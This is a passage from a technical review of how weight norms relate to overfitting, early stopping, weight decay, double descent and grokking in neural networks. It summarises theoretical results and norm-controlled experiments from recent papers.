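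Town and colleagues don't prove a bound on test error, and a small norm doesn't provide one when the inputs are orthogonal. For such inputs, the minimum norm needed to fit the labels depends only on the labels' sizes and signs, not on which input has which label. If all labels are +1 or −1, the minimum of ½N² for 10,000 examples is between 100 and 141 for every possible labelling. So for any random labels on these inputs, some network with ½N² no greater than 141 fits them. The low-norm proposal depends on random labels needing a larger norm than true ones, and almost all of that difference disappears when the inputs are orthogonal.

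## Slow norm growth and early stopping in solvable models

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a model in which fitting noise requires a far larger weight norm than fitting signal, which is not true with orthogonal inputs. The norm grows so slowly that the network learns the pattern in its data long before it can memorise the noise. This is the strongest theoretical argument that norm dynamics limit overfitting.

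### Why memorising noise takes a large norm

The network averages the outputs of m hidden units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$$

Each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. Its label is φ(⟨u, x⟩) + ε, where u is a fixed direction, φ is a non-linear function and ε is noise with standard deviation τ. The signal depends only on the input's component along u, so the network has to learn u. There are n = αmd training examples, so α is the number of examples per first-layer weight.

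The first-layer vectors w_i always have length 1, so the output weights determine the network's capacity. Montanari and Urbani measure these weights by the ℓ1 norm of the second layer, the sum of |a_i|/m, which is the average absolute value of the a_i. In the theory, the a_i all start equal and stay equal, so the norm is their common value, a.

Learning the signal takes only a moderate a, because every hidden unit can turn towards u and their outputs then add up. Noise has no common direction to turn towards. If the labels are pure noise, the network can fit them only if its Gaussian complexity is at least τ. (Gaussian complexity is Rademacher complexity with Gaussian random numbers in place of coin flips.) By Bartlett's weight-size theorem, this complexity is at most La√(d/n), where L depends on the activation function σ. Fitting the noise therefore requires

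$$a \;\ge\; \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}} \;=\; \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\alpha m}$$

With τ = 0.6, L = 1 and α = 0.3, a has to reach at least 3.3 in a network with 100 hidden units and 33 in one with 10,000. Rescaling the weights can't remove this requirement, because the first layer has a fixed length and squared loss forces the outputs to match the targets.

### Why it takes so long

Gradient flow changes each a_i at a rate of α times the average, over the training examples, of the current error multiplied by the unit's output. For a unit that points along u, the signal makes this average of order 1. Noise gives an average of only about √(d/n), which is of order 1/√m, even in the best direction. At that speed, the norm takes a time of order m to reach the level of order √m needed to fit the noise.

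This rough estimate agrees with Montanari and Urbani's analysis of pure noise, where a grows in proportion to t/√m between times √m and m. They use dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a huge number of interacting weights with a few equations for their averages. For data with a signal and a small initial a, it gives three periods of training:

| Training time t | Norm a | Errors |
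|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | Well below √m | Training error falls slowly, test error barely changes |
| Order m and later | Approaches a fixed multiple of √m | Training error falls to zero, test error rises |

In the first period the hidden units turn towards u, and the generalisation gap is negligible. If the activation function matches the target function, test error reaches the lowest value that the noise allows. In the last period the network fits the noise and the hidden units turn away from u, until their overlap with u is only of order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

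One simulation has τ = 0.3 and a target function with a variance of 1.07, of which 0.9 comes from its linear part. Test error, defined as half the mean squared error, should first fall from about 0.58 to 0.045 and then rise. The formula for networks with large output weights gives a final value between 0.13 and 0.15, about as bad as the best linear prediction or slightly worse.

The weight norm levels off when the training error reaches zero, since no error remains to increase it. By then, the model has fully overfit. The slow growth before this plateau protects against overfitting only if training stops in time, ideally at the end of the first period, when the norm is still small and about to grow.

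The timing of the norm's largest growth is less certain for data with a signal than for pure noise. The first correction to the early dynamics grows like t/m, so a would stay close to its early value until t approaches m. Montanari and Urbani expect the rise to order √m to come at a time proportional to m, but their numerical solutions don't show conclusively how long the rise lasts.

They conclude that overfitting starts later in larger networks. But their comparison holds α fixed, so a network with ten times as many hidden units also gets ten times as much data. By the rough estimate above, memorising noise takes about n/d times as long as learning the signal. This suggests that the number of examples per input dimension causes the delay, and that widening a network without adding data wouldn't delay overfitting.

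### What happens when the norm is fixed or starts large

The same theory covers networks whose output weights stay at γ√m throughout training. Gradient flow fits pure noise perfectly when γ is above a critical value, but below that value the training error never reaches zero. When the norm is free to grow, the training error at each moment is close to the value it would eventually reach if the norm were fixed at its current value, because the rest of the network adjusts quickly while the norm rises slowly. Whether the two errors are exactly equal in the limit remains open.

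In this model, unlike in a normalised layer, the norm limits memorisation, and capping *a* would stop the network from fitting the noise.

A large initial norm removes the protection. If a starts at order √m and above the critical level, the network already has enough capacity to memorise its training data. It fits the data in a time of order 1, while a hardly changes. The first-layer weights move a lot, but at right angles to u once the network has learned the linear part of the target, so test error stays high. The network overfits completely, but tracking only the norm would not detect this.

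### Simulations, proofs and approximations

Montanari and Urbani also trained real two-layer networks with SGD. On pure noise with τ = 0.6, both the norm and the training error closely followed the theory. When they divided time by m and the norm by √m, the curves for networks of different widths nearly coincided. They ran similar comparisons on data with a signal and 200 input dimensions. All of these runs used the artificial data that the theory assumes, so they test its approximations but not whether it applies to photographs or text.

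The main approximation concerns the error on each training example, which is a random function of the weights. The theory replaces it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Montanari and Urbani expect the three periods to survive without this step, and they prove part of the picture for the original network. Under gradient flow, no output weight can grow faster than linearly:

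$$\max_i |a_i(t)| \le a_0 + a_1 t$$

Here a₀ bounds the initial output weights and a₁ doesn't depend on m. If the activation function is bounded, the generalisation gap is then at most

$$C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

So overfitting can't begin before a time of order m^(1/4), where m is the number of hidden units. For a million hidden units, m^(1/4) is about 32, while the theory predicts overfitting at a time of order one million. The proof confirms that wide networks overfit late, but its bound is far too weak to confirm the predicted time.

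The plateau also depends on squared loss. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, the norm would keep growing logarithmically. A slow start could still delay memorisation, but the theory doesn't cover that case. The theory also assumes Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a single direction, with a linear part that makes the direction easy to find.

### Losing features without memorising

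A network can lose its features without having memorised anything. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, study almost the same network but train it with SGD on a fresh batch at every step, so it never sees an example twice. In the limit of many hidden units, two numbers describe it, the norm a and the alignment R between the hidden units and the true direction:

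$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\tfrac12\,a(1-R^2)\{2S'(R)-aT'(R)\},\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=S(R)-aT(R)$$

The function S describes how well a unit's output matches the target at alignment R, and T describes how strongly the units' outputs overlap. The alignment changes quickly at first while a stays nearly constant. Then both drift slowly along a curve where the bracket in the first equation is zero.

The direction of the drift depends on the non-linear parts of the target and the activation function. Suppose both have a quadratic part, but with opposite signs. A well-aligned unit gets the linear part of the target right and the quadratic part wrong. The network can reduce this error by decreasing R and increasing a. This shrinks the unwanted quadratic part while keeping the product aR, which determines the linear part, about the same. When R is small, the equations imply that a grows like t^(1/3) and R falls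 like t^(−1/3), with no plateau.

With fresh data, training follows the gradient of the test loss, so test error keeps falling while the features disappear. A growing norm and fading features therefore don't prove that a network is overfitting. Imai and colleagues also find that larger initial output weights make this unlearning less likely. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, however, with larger initial output weights the network can overfit without learning features.

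### Early stopping in logistic regression

The case for stopping early is more rigorous for linear classifiers. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse a linear classifier trained with two-class cross-entropy on noisy labels. The labels are drawn at random with probabilities set by a true weight vector, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. The inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so gradient descent can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and the weight norm then grows without limit.

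This growth makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. If an input has a 75% chance of the label +1, its score should be log 3, or about 1.1. As the norm grows, the score of almost every input goes to plus or minus infinity, and the predicted probability goes to 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues prove that the test loss then goes to infinity and that the mean squared error of the probabilities stays above a positive constant. If training stops at the right time, the test loss approaches its lowest possible value as the data set grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

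The test loss can be terrible while the predicted classes are fine, as in the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues also prove that the classes can suffer. They consider problems in which only a few directions matter and the number of input dimensions exceeds the number of examples n by a factor of order log n. Any classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the minimum by at least about

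$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

up to constants. Halving this bound requires log n to quadruple, so 1,000 examples would have to become 10¹². For early-stopped gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy required.

This harm comes from fitting noisy labels, so shrinking the weights afterwards would not undo it. A large norm is only a sign that training has gone on long enough to fit those labels.

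Early stopping keeps the weight norm low for the training loss it reaches. Wu and colleagues' lemma covers gradient descent that starts from zero with a small enough learning rate. If training stops just before the loss falls to that of any chosen weight vector v, the stopped weights are at most ‖v‖ away from v, so their norm is at most 2‖v‖. No other solution with the same training loss can therefore have much less than half the norm of the stopped weights. The lemma proves a version of the low-norm proposal, but for a classifier that has not yet fitted all its labels.

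Early stopping also resembles an explicit penalty on the weights. After t steps at learning rate η, compare the weights with those that minimise

$$\text{training loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta t}$$

The angle between the early-stopped and penalised weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the norm of the first is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the second. Doubling the training time thus acts roughly like halving the penalty. These bounds hold for every smooth convex loss, but they are loose. For some separable data sets, the distance between the two solutions grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

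The stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so people usually watch the error on held-out examples instead.

### Measuring the penalty that early stopping implies

In linear regression, the implied penalty has an exact formula. Suppose the loss has curvature s in some direction, and gradient flow starts from zero. At time t, the weight in that direction has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance to its final value. A penalty of strength λ would stop it at s/(s + λ) of that distance. Setting the two fractions equal gives

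$$\lambda(s)=\frac{s}{e^{st}-1}$$

At t = 10, the penalty is about 0.095 in a direction with curvature 0.01 but only 0.000045 in one with curvature 1. Early stopping therefore mostly restrains the weights in directions where the training inputs vary little.

No such formula exists for most deep networks, so Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the penalty from the gradient instead. If training stops early, the gradient g of the loss isn't zero. The method assumes that the weights θ nevertheless minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty, in which case the gradient of the penalty must be −g. For a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm, its gradient is λθ, and the best estimate by least squares is

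$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{\langle g,\theta\rangle}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

In a one-weight regression with curvature 1 and a target of 1, gradient flow reaches w = 0.632 at t = 1, where the downhill slope is 0.368. The estimate is 0.368/0.632, or 0.58, which matches the exact formula.

The method recovered the quadratic penalty that early stopping implies in linear regression and explicit penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added. They also used it to estimate how strongly dropout acts as a penalty on the squared norm in deep networks. The strength varied with the dropout rate and the architecture.

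A good fit between the two gradients doesn't prove that a penalty of this kind shaped the network. Rudoler and colleagues therefore also suggest retraining the network with the estimated penalty in place of early stopping or dropout, to see whether it reaches the same weights.

The size of λ̂ matters as well as the quality of the fit. Ji and Telgarsky proved that in some homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy, the weights eventually align with the negative gradient. The gradient of a squared-norm penalty would then match the loss gradient almost perfectly, even though nothing stops the norm from growing. In that case, λ̂ would fall towards zero.

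### Weight decay and training beyond a perfect fit

Weight decay can make it worthwhile to continue training after the network has fitted its data. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study a broad family of deep networks trained with squared loss and a weight penalty λ/2 · ‖θ‖². As long as the sum of loss and penalty stays below its initial value, the norm obeys

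$$\|\theta\|^2 \le \|\theta_0\|^2 + \frac{2\mathcal{L}_0}{\lambda}$$

where θ₀ and 𝓛₀ are the initial weights and loss. With an initial loss of 1 and λ = 0.001, the squared norm can rise by at most 2,000.

This ceiling doesn't prevent memorisation. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin prove that, under their conditions, gradient descent gets close to a global minimum of the training loss, excluding the penalty. This result places no condition on the labels, so it also covers random ones. It requires one layer to have more weights than there are target numbers in the training set, which gives the network ample capacity.

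For test error, they divide the input space into cells based on the training examples and split the error into three parts:

- **Data error** reflects label noise and how well the training inputs represent the target function within each cell.
- **Optimisation error** comes from what the network has not yet fitted on the training set.
- **Prediction variation error** measures how much the learned function oscillates within the cells.

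A network can fit its training data early while its output still varies wildly at inputs between the training examples. If the network is approximately homogeneous in the relevant region and stays near a global minimum for long enough, a bound on this variation keeps falling. Test error can then fall late in training, as in grokking.

Longer training helps in this theory but hurts in Montanari and Urbani's. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Montanari and Urbani use noisy labels and no weight decay. Weight decay might smooth the function between training examples, but the bound still contains a label-noise error that further training doesn't remove.

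The theory gives sufficient conditions for delayed generalisation but no formula for when it will occur. It assumes that the layers are analytic (given by a convergent power series near every point), which excludes ordinary ReLUs. It also assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero when all weights are zero.

### Double descent with a norm in place of size

The norm of a fully trained model also changes with the model's size. In many models, test error peaks when the number of weights p is close to the number of training examples n, then falls again as p increases, a pattern called double descent. *The φ Curve* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens to double descent when the norm of the weights replaces their number as the measure of capacity.

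Random-feature models are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values. When the number of output weights, p, exceeds the number of training examples, n, the model uses the smallest output weights that fit the data. Label noise then adds an amount proportional to p/(p − n) to the squared norm, so memorising noise increases the norm most when the model has barely enough weights to do it. The factor is 11 when p is 10% larger than n, and 2 when p is twice n.

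Past the peak in test error, adding weights lowers both the norm and the test error, and the relationship between the two is nearly linear. The double descent therefore disappears when test error is plotted against the norm, because the second descent is a return to lower norms. This supports the idea that a large norm indicates fitted noise.

The norm still doesn't determine the test error. The same norm occurs at two model sizes, one with fewer weights than examples and one with more, and in the random-feature model the larger one predicts better. An earlier version of the paper, *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, also gives formulas for linear regression, where the smaller model can predict better. Suppose the true weights have a squared norm of 10, the noise variance is 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance.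 At a fitted squared norm of 10.5, the test error above the noise level is 0.5 with more examples than weights and 5.5 with fewer examples than weights.

In the same regression problem, with the best penalty on the squared norm N, the test error above the noise level equals 10 − N. A larger norm then means better predictions, because the model has recovered more of the signal. The penalty limits how much noise the model fits, and the number of examples determines how close N can get to 10.

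## Experiments that set the norm directly

In random-feature models, the weight norm and the test error fall together as the model grows, but the experimenter changes the model's size rather than setting the norm. An experiment that sets the norm directly can keep the data, architecture and starting weights the same, so any difference in the results comes from the norm or something it affects.

The weight norm affects the size of the outputs in a network without normalisation layers. In any network, it also affects how far an update of a given length turns the weights. A run with smaller weights might therefore learn something different, or learn the same thing sooner. To tell which, an experiment also has to vary or match the size of the updates.

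### Fixed norms

Wen and colleagues fix the norm with Hyperball, a wrapper that takes each update u from another optimiser, such as Adam or Muon, and applies it as follows:

$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\text{Normalize}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\cdot\text{Normalize}(u_t)\big)$$

Hyperball keeps the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix at R, its value at the start of training. Each step scales the update to norm ηR, subtracts it from the weights, and scales the result back to norm R. With η = 0.01, an update at right angles to the weights turns them by 0.57 degrees, regardless of the gradient's size. Hyperball thus sets the norm and the turning speed directly, while weight decay would produce an equilibrium norm and a turning speed indirectly.

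Fixing the norm of a matrix need not remove any function the network could compute. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a vector h by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ. If a weight matrix W comes next, the result is

$$f(h) = W\big(\gamma \odot \text{RMSNorm}(h)\big)$$

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling W and halving γ leaves f unchanged, so the gain can supply whatever scale the fixed matrix lacks. The argument covers one matrix with its own gain. Where several matrices share a gain, it can't absorb a separate scale for each. Hyperball leaves the gains and the embeddings free, because their size can affect what the model computes.

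Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, measuring how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. With ordinary weight decay, Muon's advantage over AdamW was about 10% at the largest size. With Hyperball, it was 20 to 30% and grew with longer training.

The best learning rate also varied less with model size. As Wen and colleagues increased the depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and two to four with weight decay. They tried learning rates spaced by a factor of √2, so the shift with Hyperball was a single step.

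The gain was much smaller on a public benchmark with a fixed model and data set. Muon took 3,325 steps with either method, and its final loss was 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 with weight decay. Adam benefited more from Hyperball, reaching a slightly lower loss in 4,875 steps instead of the 5,625 it took with weight decay.

### Norms that grow slowly

The norm doesn't have to stay fixed to get this benefit. In October 2026, Glentis and colleagues introduced MuonGS, which removes the part of each Muon update O that points along the weights:

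$$\tilde O_t = O_t - \frac{\langle W_t, O_t\rangle}{\|W_t\|^2}\,W_t$$

The remaining update is at right angles to the weights, so the squared norm grows by only η²‖Õ‖² per step. At a constant learning rate, the norm then grows no faster than √t. For example, a 768-by-768 matrix that starts at norm 28 and trains for 100,000 steps with η = 0.005 can reach a norm of at most 52 under MuonGS. Under plain Muon, it could reach about 13,900 in the worst case, where every update points straight outwards.

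Glentis and colleagues argue that training can keep progressing only if the learning rate divided by the norm, summed over all steps, keeps growing. This sum grows in proportion to the number of steps T when the norm is fixed, at least as fast as √T under MuonGS, and possibly only as fast as log T under plain Muon. The condition is necessary for the weights to keep moving relative to their size, but it doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

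In models with 160 and 400 million weights, MuonGS did better than Muon with Hyperball in the longer runs. Muon with Hyperball would have needed an estimated 7 to 15% more tokens to reach the same loss. Glentis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, model size and run length. MuonGS lets the norm grow, so its advantage is hard to explain if a plateau is valuable in itself.

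These experiments concern optimisation more than overfitting. Language models usually see each piece of text about once in pretraining, so training loss and test loss stay close and there is little memorisation for a smaller norm to prevent.

### Weight decay on and off

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared training with and without weight decay on images seen many times and on text seen about once. They found that weight decay helped in both cases, but in different ways.

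A ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. Some runs started at a learning rate of 0.001 and others at 0.1 or 0.25, and all used 0.001 for the second half. Runs with the same decay coefficient ended with the same weight norm and training loss, but those that started at a high learning rate had lower test error. The final norm therefore can't account for the difference in test error.

Weight decay still lowered the test error, although it didn't stop networks from fitting all their training images. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that it does so by keeping SGD noisy. Without decay, the weights can grow until the cross-entropy loss and its gradients nearly vanish. With decay and a high learning rate, the loss levels off above zero and the random differences between batches keep disturbing the weights. They conjecture that the average of the weights then approaches a stationary point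 of

$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\,\|J(w)\|_F^2$$

Here 𝓛 is the training loss, σ is the strength of the noise, and J describes how much the network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The last term favours solutions whose outputs change little under such small weight changes.

To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet with many combinations of η and λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors, and an intermediate value of ηλ gave the lowest error. J shrank as ηλ rose, which the conjecture predicts. But in a CIFAR-10 experiment, the trend across learning rates reversed when they lowered the learning rate at the end instead of averaging the weights. The evidence that noise matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular penalty.

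The text experiments used a GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was almost no overfitting to reduce. Decay still lowered the final training loss. Another model was then trained without decay, with its learning rate adjusted at every step so that the ratio of learning rate to weight norm matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided throughout training.

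This control separates the effect of the norm from that of the step size. The matched model had larger weights but learned at the same speed and reached the same loss, so weight decay had helped by keeping the steps large relative to the weights.

The match held in 32-bit arithmetic, but the matched runs diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers less exactly. In a separate test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay stayed stable. Small weights can therefore matter for numerical reasons even when they wouldn't change the function in exact arithmetic.

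Later experiments support the view that the step size explains much of the benefit. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the run with decay had a higher loss at first, but its loss fell below the other run's as the learning rate dropped. Larger relative steps move the weights further but also add noise, which hides the progress until the learning rate drops. Using a higher learning rate for the whole run doesn't replace decay, because the norm then grows in proportion. In the 160-million-weight model of Glentis and colleagues, the best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 22.49 without decay and about 22.0 with it.

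D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty on the weights. That goes beyond their evidence, particularly for language models that see the same text many times. In the 2025 comparison with diffusion models, removing decay badly hurt an ordinary language model trained on repeated data. Changing the decay changes both the norm and the relative step size, so either change could explain that result. A run without decay but with the same relative step sizes could show which one does.

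### Grokking at a particular norm

Grokking is a delayed rise in test accuracy after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers usually study it on modular addition, where the network takes two numbers and predicts the remainder of their sum after division by a prime. With the prime 97, there are only 9,409 possible pairs, and the network trains on a fraction of them.

Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* (2022) that the weight norm explains the delay. In the summary by Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, solutions that generalise lie at moderate norms. A network that has memorised its data at a larger norm has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights:

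$$\|w(t)\| \approx e^{-\gamma t}\,\|w_0\|$$

The rate γ is proportional to the decay coefficient, so halving the coefficient doubles the wait.

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (March 2026), Manir and Rupa looked for such a threshold in six configurations, with one run each. They recorded the root-mean-square weight when test accuracy reached 99%. The table includes GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

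| Network | Decay coefficient | Steps from fitting to generalising | Typical weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 |
| GELU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| GELU, width 512 | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| ReLU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

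The five networks of width 512 generalised at similar norms after very different delays. Manir and Rupa emphasise that GELU and ReLU networks had nearly the same norm although ReLU took 6.9 times as long, but those runs used different decay coefficients. When both used 0.0005, ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

One interpretation of the similar norms at generalisation is that they reflect a threshold that depends mainly on width. But by the time the networks generalised, their norms had fallen most of the way to a plateau, where the norm changes little. The values would therefore be similar whenever generalisation happened, even if the norm had no influence on the timing.

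*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) followed 20 configurations and found a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation in 14. In all 14, the weight norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorisation didn't predict the length of the delay, but networks whose norms shrank faster generalised sooner. Stronger weight decay could cause both the faster shrinking and the earlier generalisation, so this study doesn't establish the cause either.

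### Holding the norm during grokking

If a threshold exists, a network held above it should never generalise. Truong and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with a two-layer network on addition modulo 59, which has 3,481 pairs. Without intervention, the network generalised at a norm of about 54.6. To hold the norm at a chosen value, they waited until the network had memorised its training pairs and then rescaled all its weights after every step. They ran each setting with 16 random seeds, and the table gives median times to 90% test accuracy.

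| Norm held | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm, so 54.6 is not a threshold. But the norm had a large effect on the timing. Over most of this range, the time T grew exponentially with the norm:

$$T \propto e^{7.4\,\rho}$$

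where ρ is the norm divided by 54.6. Holding the norm higher by a tenth of 54.6 thus roughly doubles the wait. At the lower learning rate, no run at norm 71.0 generalised within 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a large norm prevents generalisation.

Smaller relative steps can't explain why generalisation took longer at the larger norm. An update of the same length rotates the weight vector 35% less at norm 71.0 than at 46.4, but generalisation took 19 times as long. Multiplying the learning rate by eight shortened the delay only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

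The size of the outputs is a more likely explanation. This network has no normalisation, so larger weights produce larger margins. Once the network fits its training pairs, these larger margins bring the cross-entropy loss closer to zero, leaving less gradient to turn the weights towards a better solution. In a one-layer attention model without normalisation, holding the norm 15% above its usual value raised the median time from 6,608 steps to 73,966. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two.

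The effect also requires a sustained change in the norm. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let them train freely, the norm drifted back and the time to generalise changed by at most about 15%.

Two further results limit the finding. Holding the norm low gave no speedup over stronger weight decay that led to the same norm. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few bits of a longer string, holding the norm high gave the same delay as weaker decay. Modular addition was the only task where holding the norm high produced delays that no decay setting reproduced.

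Grokking doesn't require a falling norm either. Truong and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose.

### Changing the representation or the direction of growth

Two months earlier, an overlapping team had concluded that the norm was not the main cause. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied the values in a transformer's last hidden layer. They measured how evenly the variation in these values spreads over d directions:

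$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k\log p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of the variance in direction k. The spectral entropy H̃ is 1 if all directions have equal shares and 0 if one direction has all the variance. In all ten runs on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 before the network generalised. The weight norm rose while the network memorised its data and then levelled off, so the important change took place during the plateau.

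In ten runs, mixing 10% of another example's hidden values into each example's during training, to slow the fall in entropy, raised the average time to generalise from 14,360 steps to 19,420. Another 30 runs kept the mixing and also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs. Of these, 28 generalised, after 22,664 steps on average.

The delay in the norm-matched runs can't come from a different norm, so something other than the norm can delay grokking. The norm may still have an effect, which the experiment didn't test because it never varied the norm. Mixing also adds interference to every example, which could slow learning in ways that don't involve the entropy. The rescaling might have contributed too, since the delay was longer with it than without. A control with rescaling but no mixing would settle this. The entropy also fell in networks without attention that never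 generalised, so a concentrated representation isn't sufficient for generalisation.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) introduces ⊥Grad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that only scales up the outputs, much as MuonGS does with Muon's updates. Growing outputs can eventually stop training because numerical precision is limited. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 when an example's margin m exceeds about 17. The gradient computed from that example can then be exactly zero, even if the network hasn't yet learned to generalise.

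Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, act on the hidden values instead of the weights. They add a penalty that keeps the length of each hidden vector h near √d, where d is its number of entries:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\left(\|h\|-\sqrt d\right)^2$$

With five seeds on addition modulo 97, the penalty cut the time to generalise from 15,540 epochs under strong weight decay to 2,460. A penalty that pushed the hidden values towards zero took about 15,000 epochs, roughly as long as weight decay, so smaller values are not always better and the target length seems to matter. The first penalty helped less in a transformer, where it cut the time from 8,000 epochs to 5,200. In a model with 10 million weights that learned three-digit addition, it cut the time from 22,500 steps to 9,800, with three seeds.

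### Speed or solution?

The effect of a change in regularisation may depend on when it happens, with some changes altering the solution and others only how soon the network reaches it. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested this on three small tasks: judging whether two numbers have the same parity, sparse parity and modular addition. They created 239,260 branches from 70 training runs. In each branch, they briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and continued training. The sample is less varied than the number of branches suggests, because the branches come from only 70 runs, all chosen because they showed a clear grokking delay.

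Early in the delay, a stronger pulse of weight decay sometimes hastened generalisation and sometimes delayed it. When the pulse came later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay consistently made the network generalise sooner.

Lin and Wang also compared the solutions that each branch and its original run had found when they reached 95% test accuracy. They measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between the two sets of weights. For early pulses, the loss often rose in the middle, meaning a barrier separated the two solutions. For late pulses, the barrier almost disappeared while the shift in timing remained. On modular addition, the barriers were low well before the timing effects became orderly. The lack of a barrier is good evidence that late pulses mostly changed the speed of learning, though it doesn't prove that the two networks compute the same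 function.

The weight norm doesn't explain this shift. In the 30 runs on the first task, the norm stayed within about 4% of the value it had when the network fitted its data, and its small changes were unrelated to the growing order in the responses. As in the spectral entropy experiment, the network's response to training changed greatly while the norm stayed nearly flat.

In normalised networks, the norm mostly affects training speed, as the matched GPT-2 runs show. GPT-2 isn't exactly scale-invariant, but it was close enough for the loss curves to coincide. In networks without normalisation, the norm also affects how much gradient remains after the training data are fitted. In the experiment on addition modulo 59, this changed only when the networks generalised, but that timing determines what a network has learned if training stops early. After 20,000 steps at the lower learning rate,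 the networks held at norm 46.4 had generalised, and those held at 71.0 had not.

Strong enough regularisation can prevent a network from fitting its training data. Manir and Rupa found that a four-layer network without normalisation generalised fastest at a decay coefficient of 0.001. At 0.002, none of three runs reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. Too small a norm can also prevent a network from generalising while still letting it memorise the training data. Truong and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 31 while holding its norm 15% below the usual value. It fitted the training pairs but did not generalise in the time allowed.

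These grokking tasks have a few thousand examples, exact rules and no wrong labels. There is no noise to memorise, so the experiments can show only how soon a network finds the rule. A direct test of whether the norm limits overfitting would train an unnormalised network on partly random labels while holding its norm fixed. Montanari and Urbani's theory predicts that, at least with squared loss, the network would not fit the noise if the norm were low enough.
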